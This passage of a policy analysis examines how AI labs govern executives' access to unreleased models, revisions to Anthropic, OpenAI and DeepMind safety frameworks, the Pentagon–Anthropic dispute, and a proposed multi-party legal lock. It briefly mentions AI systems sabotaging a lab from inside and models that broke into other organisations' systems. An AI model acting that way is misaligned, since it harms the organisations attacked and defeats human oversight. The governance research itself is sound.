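| Automatic notice | The committee hears within minutes | An administrator, or directors who don't read it | No; OpenAI briefs the SSC regularly |
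| Protected head of security | She can refuse safely | A chief executive who goes around her | No |
| Director's delegate | The accounts don't work | Someone with the deepest administrative rights | No |

Labs seldom publish this kind of detail, so some entries in the last column could be wrong. All four measures work only if the board is willing to use them. At Meta, Zuckerberg could replace the directors who adopted them. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit choose most or all of their companies' directors, which makes it much harder for a leader to replace the board, so those two labs would gain the most from the measures.

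### How to find out

A lab could settle much of this argument with records it probably already has. It could search the past year of its identity system's history for every change that removed a log or an approver for a senior person, then check the committee's papers to see which of those changes the directors heard about, and when. If they heard about nearly all of them within days, the case for relying on boards would be much stronger than it looks from outside. If they heard about none, it would be hard to argue that the board controls access in practice. Finding no such changes would be reassuring about the lab's leaders, but it would be little evidence about the board.

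A drill would fill that gap. With the committee chair's permission, an administrator would create an unlogged account in an executive's name, and the chair would time how long it took for word of the account to reach her through normal channels. Few people should know beforehand, because staff who expect a drill will report the account promptly. OpenAI could also publish the contract that defines the SSC's approval right, and both companies could disclose who can dismiss their heads of security. The outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI would be well placed to check the drill's results if the companies let them see the identity system.

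## Do leaders weaken their own rules under competitive pressure?

People who want outsiders to approve changes to security rules often cite the labs' own history. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each revised their published frameworks for handling severe risks, and some revisions removed or softened earlier promises. People who trust lab leaders with the rules can cite other revisions that added safeguards, some of them expensive. The two sides mostly agree on what changed, but disagree about how much of the loosening competition caused and whether leaders who relax a public promise would also relax an access rule that outsiders never see.

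### Ten revisions

The table lists the main documented changes. "Looser" means only that the new text allows something the old text ruled out, or requires fewer checks, so a looser rule may still be sensible. Most of the Anthropic entries come from the changelog in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), where the company explains nearly every version. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy.

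| Date and framework | Before | After | Direction | Approval and notice | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024, Anthropic 2.0 | Full model tests every three months | Every six months, or after a fourfold rise in effective computing power; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Mixed | Board; same day | The short interval led to rushed tests |
| Feb 2025, Google DeepMind 2 | Security levels not tied to particular capabilities | A recommended level for each dangerous capability, though adoption may depend on rivals | Mixed | Approver unclear; announced with the text | To show where theft would matter most |
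| Mar 2025, Anthropic 2.1 | Define tests for the next safety level by the time models reach the current one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards go up; new weapons threshold | Mixed | Board; same day | Capabilities don't fall into neat levels |
| Apr 2025, OpenAI 2 | Four risk levels; persuasion included | Two levels; persuasion handled elsewhere; requirements adjustable after a rival's release | Mostly looser, but tighter on internal use | Approver unclear; announced with the text | Clearer levels; rivals can change the risk |
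| May 2025, Anthropic 2.2 | ASL-3 security need not stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It need not stop any sophisticated or state-compromised insider | Looser | Board; same day | Theft by insiders adds little to the risks ASL-3 addresses |
| Sep 2025, Google DeepMind 3 | Safety case reviews before external launches | Reviews before some large internal deployments too; new threshold for harmful manipulation | Tighter | Approver unclear; announced with the text | New research on manipulation and misalignment |
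| Feb 2026, Anthropic 3.0 | No training or release without adequate safeguards | A promise to delay only in certain competitive situations; regular public risk reports | Looser on pausing, tighter on disclosure | Board; same day | Stopping alone could let less careful developers set the pace |
| Apr 2026, Anthropic 3.2 | The trust has no formal role in outside reviews | The trust can request them and must approve the reviewers | Tighter | Board; same day | None in the changelog |
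| Jul 2026, Anthropic 3.4 | All regular-clearance staff get unredacted risk reports | At least 200 employees get them; the public version must disclose redactions | Mixed | Board; on or before the effective date | Some information is too sensitive to share across a growing company |
| Aug 2026, OpenAI rewrite | A framework dating mostly from 2023 | New text in preparation; stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards | Tighter so far | Approver unclear; announced before the new text | Models are nearing or reaching critical thresholds |

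Anthropic dates its public log entries to the day each version took effect, so outsiders seem to have had little or no time to object beforehand. The company has also loosened its amendment rule, though only very slightly. In 2025 it promised to publish new versions before they took effect, but the July 2026 text lets it publish them the day they take effect.

Some of the loosened rules were poor ones. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of model tests three days after the three-month deadline. The next version doubled the interval to six months. The explanation is reasonable, since teams had been running frequent tests when they could have been designing better ones, though it could look as if Anthropic moved the deadline because it had missed it.

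The July 2026 change to risk reports is harder to classify. Sending unredacted reports to fewer employees makes leaks less likely, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice if a leader described the company's safeguards inaccurately.

The law may enforce different documents from these voluntary frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European requirements, and Anthropic addresses SB 53's requirements in separate documents. A company might therefore be able to weaken its better-known policy without triggering the legal duty to justify a material change.

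### The week before ASL-3

Anthropic's revision of May 14, 2025 is the most relevant to access rules. It narrowed the range of insiders that the ASL-3 security rules were meant to protect against. The rules had previously left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the revision also left out sophisticated insiders acting on their own. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed under ASL-3 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

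Anthropic gave two reasons, one for each danger the standard addressed. The first danger was that a model could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. This danger grows as more people get access to a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, was more likely to cause this than theft of the weights. Few employees might be capable of stealing the weights, so protecting against them wouldn't reduce the risk much. The second danger was an AI system able to do AI research. Anthropic was mainly worried that the system would sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

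This is a decent argument about weapons, but it depends on how many employees count as sophisticated insiders. The term covers people who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many there are. If they're a large share of the technical staff, the change may also have weakened protection against outsiders, since a criminal group could hack one of those employees and use their access.

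In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it could meet the standard without showing that its controls would stop sophisticated insiders. That category surely includes a chief executive who can order access for himself. The company did keep requiring two people to authorize access to model weights.

The timing gives reason to suspect that competitive pressure influenced the change. If Anthropic couldn't meet the old standard, it had to change the standard, delay Claude Opus 4 or break its promise, and a delay would have put it at a disadvantage against competitors. But Anthropic didn't mention competitors in its explanation, and companies often discover problems with a rule when they are about to apply it. The public record is consistent with Anthropic changing the standard because it was about to fail it or because it had found a badly drafted footnote.

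### The argument from rivals' conduct

Anthropic openly cited competition when it revised its safety policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. A footnote let Anthropic consider lowering those safeguards if a rival had reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, but required it to acknowledge the overall risk and make the case for regulation to the US government. Version 3.0, the February revision, made this exception the basis of the policy.

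Anthropic argues that society's risk depends on every developer. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models or influence public policy. So Anthropic says it can't commit unconditionally to the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company also cited the speed of AI development and the lack of federal agreement on regulation.

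This is a serious argument, and someone who cares only about reducing total risk could accept it. But every lab can make it. Suppose five labs each add two percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would leave at least eight of the ten points in place, so all five continue. Anthropic recognises this as a collective action problem and hopes conditional promises will help. It promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. If it has strong evidence that all competitors that have such models, or are about to, are careful, it promises to match their safety and to delay development until it does.

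Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. This is probably both the most likely situation and the one in which leaders would be most tempted to abandon a pause. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to its leaders.

OpenAI's version of the argument keeps more of the original promise. Under its April 2025 framework, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't increase (The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the company would first confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective. OpenAI isn't known to have used the clause. If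 it does, and it keeps to these conditions, outsiders should at least hear about it.

Labs that stay more protective than their worst competitor could still let standards slide. If one lab drops most of its safeguards and a second relaxes to slightly above that level, a third can relax to just above the second. GovAI similarly feared that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but on balance it preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company wouldn't keep. Zvi Mowshowitz also gave Anthropic credit for admitting the change in advance, but he thought people had relied on the old promises and that breaking them would make future coordination harder.

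Anthropic added a check on its own use of the argument. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report and decide whether to go ahead with development. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in that decision, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. The extra check is well placed, because an executive in a hurry is likely to be swayed by competitors' carelessness. But the company's own staff judge whether the comparison plays a "major role", and its leaders could describe a decision driven by competition in other terms.

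Amodei argues that competition can also push standards up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice after a few recruits did this. He offers no figures and has an obvious interest in the story. The effect is plausible for practices that job candidates can see, but candidates can't compare how two labs log their chief executives' use of models.

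### How far the argument reaches

The risk of losing a lead to rivals could justify refusing to halt a training run for six months, and perhaps relaxing a security control that slows every researcher. It doesn't justify letting three executives use a model without logs, because recording their sessions would hardly slow the company down.

Competitive pressure is a poor reason to loosen the security of model weights. If a lab's leaders worry that less careful developers will get ahead, weaker security could make that more likely by letting those developers steal the weights. Strong security slows research, so a lab under pressure may still weaken it, but its leaders can't easily defend this as a way to keep careful developers in front.

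Anthropic seems to accept much of this. In the same version that dropped the pledge to pause, it recommended that once AI can fully automate or dramatically speed up AI research, developers show that even insiders with maximal access can't use it to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic said this would probably require controls or monitoring to stop employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the company's internal usage policy. Such measures would cover the chief executive's order in the test case. Mowshowitz welcomed the recommendation.

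But Anthropic made it a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't promise to follow such recommendations alone. Its own plan is to collect logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by insiders. That would be a valuable control, but the plan doesn't specify whether the chief executive may exempt himself. Controls on the chief executive seem among the easiest safeguards on the industry list for one company to adopt without waiting for its rivals.

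### The White House commitments

A study of the voluntary commitments AI companies made to the White House gives a broader view of how well companies document their security. Seven companies made the eight commitments in July 2023, and nine more joined later. One commitment was to protect unreleased model weights, including by limiting access to people whose jobs required it and running a programme to detect insider threats.

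*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the commitments, giving credit only for publicly disclosed behaviour. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero, so the other five averaged only about 54%.

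A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that met their criteria. The company may have protected its weights without disclosing how, since companies have good reasons to keep some security details private. A single round of scores also can't show whether anyone's security was getting better or worse. The result is still troubling, because companies had disclosed very little about a promise that directly concerned access. If one of them had quietly given its executives unrestricted access, its score probably wouldn't have changed.

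### Changes that leave no text behind

The revision history has the same gap, because a company can weaken a safeguard without editing its framework. Shortly before OpenAI published its April 2025 version, reports emerged that it had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. According to The Decoder, Johannes Heidecke, a senior safety official at OpenAI, replied that automation had helped the company find "a good balance". Shorter reviews are an improvement if automated tests are as good as slower human ones, but otherwise OpenAI loosened a control without changing its published requirements.

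According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes the report that it disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026 and says the team remains. A framework that assigns a duty to a team doesn't show how many people still do the work.

Even public texts can be too general to show whether a company has weakened its rules. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an assessment of the April 2025 version, praised the framework's attention to the risks of misaligned models inside the company. But the assessment also pointed out that the sections on safeguards didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, so the framework wasn't much of a commitment. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker evidence without revising the text.

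OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and planned to address it partly by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and investigating misuse of its products. Those measures are better suited to restraining customers than a leader who uses an unreleased model privately. Superior persuasion is one of the abilities that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear a small group could monopolise.

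Companies can also tighten their safety practices without revising a framework, and they have recently done so amid intense competition. OpenAI acknowledges that its new safety cases and alignment requirements slow its releases. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic postponed early training of its next model from November to January and held back the general release of new advanced models. It also said it would wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company was moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring.

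Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This is weak evidence against the idea that investors always punish restraint, since one movement in a share price can have many causes. Investors' approval also doesn't stop a competitor from catching up during the six weeks.

These delays show that leaders don't always give in to competitive pressure. But the delays came after models from both companies had broken into other organisations' systems, when regulators, customers and staff were watching closely. Leaders might behave differently without such incidents and scrutiny.

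For published promises, the answer is a qualified yes. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause partly because of what competitors might do, although it acknowledged that the situation it feared hadn't yet arisen. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also left themselves room to respond to rivals. The evidence on access rules is much weaker. The clearest loosening, in May 2025, came with a technical explanation that outsiders can't fully check, and nobody has shown that a frontier lab's leader exempted himself from controls to compete.

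### Data that would settle it

Ten revisions at three companies are too few to separate the effects of competition from those of accidents, new research and staff changes. The labs' identity systems probably contain hundreds of changes to access settings. An auditor could classify each change as tighter or looser, record who requested it and why, and compare the dates with rivals' major releases. If a lab normally loosened two settings a month but eight in the month after each major release by a rival, competitive pressure would be a very good explanation. The auditor would also have to account for the lab's own launches, since these often follow a rival's and create legitimate requests for access.

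Refused requests would be just as informative. If a lab's security team rejected most requests to relax controls before a launch, the lab would have good evidence that its rules could withstand pressure. The auditor should count changes that benefited executives separately, because a few bad exceptions for executives could go unnoticed among many reasonable ones for researchers.

Anthropic already reports noteworthy changes in its risk mitigations every three to six months, and its *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on changes to the policy itself. Without publishing the settings, the company could also report how many times it had loosened an access rule and how many of those changes benefited an officer, and include an outside evaluator's confirmation of the count.

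Before applying ASL-3 in May 2025, Anthropic presumably assessed whether its controls met the standard. If an assessment from April 2025 showed that the controls already met the older, stricter wording, the suspicion that Anthropic changed the footnote to release Claude Opus 4 on time would largely disappear. If it showed that they failed only on sophisticated insiders, the suspicion would be hard to dismiss, even if Anthropic had sound reasons for the change.

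## Does a legal lock move the danger to the state?

The government can weaken a law that stops a chief executive from loosening his company's access rules. Congress can repeal the law, an agency can rewrite the regulations under it, and officials can decline to enforce it. Some opponents of legal locks conclude that a government with power over access to advanced AI could be more dangerous than any chief executive.

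There is a strong argument that a legal lock moves the danger to the state. A lab's chief executive planning a coup would have to replace soldiers, police and officials with AI. A president already commands them, so he would need AI to replace only those who refused an illegal order. For this reason, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about heads of state as well as company leaders. A lab's leader also has rivals who may have comparable models, whereas a national regulator has authority over every lab in the country. Whoever controls the regulator could get the same exemption from all of them.

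A government that can only veto changes is less dangerous than one that controls access itself. Under the draft rule for AI labs, the regulator could stop a lab from loosening its access plan but couldn't order the lab to loosen it. Officials could still use the veto as leverage. If the White House asked for three accounts whose activity wasn't logged, a lab waiting for permission to change an expensive training system would find it hard to refuse.

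### The Pentagon's ultimatum

In early 2026, the Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) tried to make Anthropic drop two rules on what the military could do with Claude. These rules didn't cover who at Anthropic could use Claude, but the dispute is the best evidence of how officials may treat a lab whose rules restrict what they want to do.

The department had used a version of Claude since March 2025 under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn it told Anthropic to drop all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to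 agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3 under two rarely used procurement laws; Lawfare knew of only one earlier public case.

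Congress had put checks in one of these laws, section 3252 of title 10. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify congressional committees. Hegseth announced his decision first, and an under secretary wrote the four-page justification one business day later. Neither the justification nor the letters to Congress described any milder measure the department had considered. The day after the designation, the same under secretary emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

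### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under each law go to a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions on March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued. In August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, and that the section 3252 designation neither met the law's definition of a risk nor followed its required procedure. The lawsuit had already led the government to retreat from Hegseth's announcement. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War.

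The other designation, under section 4713 of title 41, went to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that had upheld the TikTok law. The court refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on September 25. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the legal definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and thought the law didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

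The section 4713 designation therefore stands for now. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

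The government has a respectable case. Hegseth told Anthropic that its competitors would never hold a veto over the department, and many people who distrust AI executives would agree that elected officials should decide how the military fights. But he could have chosen another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. Threatening a company's other business puts much more pressure on it to change a rule than switching suppliers does, and officials could use the same threat to get an exemption from logging.

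The case also showed a gap in any legal lock that covers only the lab. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the department's systems, it can't see what users ask the model, change it or shut it down. The department may keep its own logs, but a law about access inside Anthropic wouldn't protect them. The law would also have to cover copies that the government runs.

### Regulators whom the president can dismiss

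The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was among the agencies that obeyed Trump's order on Claude. The day after his post, it denied a request to authorise a Claude model and said using the model was "strictly prohibited". Lin later ruled that the NRC and several other agencies had acted without legal authority. The NRC is meant to be an independent regulator, and its rule on security plans is the main model for requiring AI labs to get consent before they loosen access rules.

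The president has also pushed the NRC to relax its own rules. In Executive Order 14300, signed on May 23, 2025, Trump told the commission to finish revising its regulations within 18 months, including by reducing unnecessary burdens in its reactor security requirements. In June 2025, he dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. A year later, the commission proposed the relaxed security rules. Some of the old requirements may well have been wasteful, but a president can press the commission to lower the standard for every plant, even though a plant has to ask the commission before it weakens its own security plan.

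The Supreme Court has since made such pressure easier to apply. In March 2025, Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although the law allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On June 29, 2026, the court ruled 6–3 for him in *Trump v. Slaughter*. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) explains that the court left nothing of a 1935 precedent that had protected the heads of independent agencies, except perhaps for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power".

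An AI regulator that approved access plans, inspected labs and suspended licences would surely exercise executive power. Even if Congress called it independent, the president could still dismiss its leaders for refusing him. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports that critics already see the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as a possible target.

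Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that such officials "exercise the president's power, not their own", and so must answer to him. This lets voters hold one person responsible for what agencies do. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the ruling turns the president's duty to execute the laws into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026). Her worry matters more for access rules, because an improper exemption could be kept secret, which would prevent voters from punishing it.

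Officials can also stop enforcing a law. Congress passed the 2024 law against TikTok with large majorities, the Supreme Court upheld it, and it took effect in January 2025. On his first day in office, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he kept extending that instruction until a joint venture took control of TikTok's US operations a year later.

### Public, slow and open to challenge

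Defenders of legal locks reply that governments usually have to change rules in public. The NRC took about 13 months to go from the executive order to a proposal on security, and then anyone could read its reasoning and comment. The chief executive in the test case can change the rules in an afternoon, and outsiders may never learn what he did. Legal locks do have this advantage, though the TikTok case suggests that it applies only when a government changes a rule, not when it ignores one.

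Courts are the other main defence, and Lin acted quickly. But she could act only because Anthropic sued, and it sued because the government had harmed it. If a lab and its regulator quietly agreed to loosen an access rule, neither would go to court. A member of the public who found out would struggle to show the kind of personal harm that federal courts require.

The two courts also treated skipped procedures differently. Lin ruled that the department's procedural errors weren't harmless. The D.C. Circuit's majority excused shortcomings under the other law because following the procedure "would not have affected" the secretary's decision, according to Anthropic's petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. If courts apply the majority's reasoning to access rules, an official who has already decided can skip the notice meant to restrain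 him. Congress could prevent this by making any approval void unless the required notice came first.

### A lock with four parties

The best reply to the objection is to divide the power, so that neither the company nor the government can loosen access alone. For an unreleased model, the division could work like this:

1. The company proposes the change. A board committee that excludes the chief executive signs a request naming the people, the model, the reason and an end date.
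2. The regulator approves or refuses the request in writing. It can narrow the change but can't widen it or propose one itself.
3. The company and regulator both notify a congressional committee, including its senior member from each party. The change can't take effect for 14 days.
4. An outside custodian, which controls the conditions for unlocking the model's weights, checks both signatures and the proof of notice. Only then does it change the conditions.

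Any of the first three parties could block a new exemption or end an existing one, though the committee would need to go to court or pass a law to do so. The custodian could refuse a request with missing papers, but couldn't judge whether the exemption was wise. The company could tighten a control with only its own signature.

If a chief executive wanted unlogged access for himself and two colleagues, he would have to persuade his directors and the regulator, then wait two weeks while members of both parties read his reasons. An official who wanted the same access would need the company to request it. The table shows what each actor could do alone.

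| Actor | What they could do alone | What would still stand in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Use a copy of the weights that never went into custody | Staff who refuse, and inspectors who look for missing copies |
| Head of the regulator | Delay or refuse requests | The company must propose any loosening |
| Custodian | Release the key without approval | Splitting the key among several custodians |
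| Congressional committee | Ignore the notice | The company and regulator must still agree |
| President | Press the company to ask and the regulator to approve | The 14-day wait, and anyone willing to object |

The president is the person outside the lab most able to defeat this arrangement. He could threaten the company's contracts, as he did with Anthropic, until its directors signed the request. He could also dismiss a regulator who refused to approve it and appoint someone who would. The custodian would then receive two genuine signatures and have no grounds to refuse. Committee members would be notified but could not veto the request, and the president's allies among them might not want to.

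Requiring a federal judge's consent to any exemption from logging would close much of this gap, because the president can't dismiss a judge. Judges already approve some secret surveillance for foreign intelligence. They have refused very few of those requests and usually hear only from the government, so the law should require an appointed lawyer to argue against each exemption. A state official could give the additional approval instead. The president can't dismiss New York's regulators either, though Congress could override the state law that gave them their power.

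Neither addition would stop a chief executive who had kept a secret copy of the model. If he and the president were working together, they could bypass the whole procedure, and only the people they needed to run the model could still stop them.

### What would change minds

The NRC could provide some of the most useful evidence, without revealing any plant's defences, by publishing how many requests to weaken security plans it received, approved and refused each year. If its refusals stayed steady after the 2025 order and the *Slaughter* decision, people who fear political control would have less reason to worry. A jump in approvals while the threats and the plants' defences stayed much the same would be a reason for more concern about relying on regulators. The numbers would need careful interpretation, since looser general rules would also change which requests plants make.

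A rehearing in the D.C. Circuit could also change minds on either side. If the full court held that officials can't skip a required step just because they have already made their decision, the notice period in a divided system would look much stronger. A ruling that they can skip it would strengthen the objection, even if Anthropic won on other grounds.

Opponents of a legal lock should also change their minds if auditors find that lab leaders regularly exempt themselves from logging. Nobody has shown that yet. Supporters of the lock should reconsider if officials use an approval power to get private access for themselves, or if a regulator who refuses such a request loses her job and her successor grants it.
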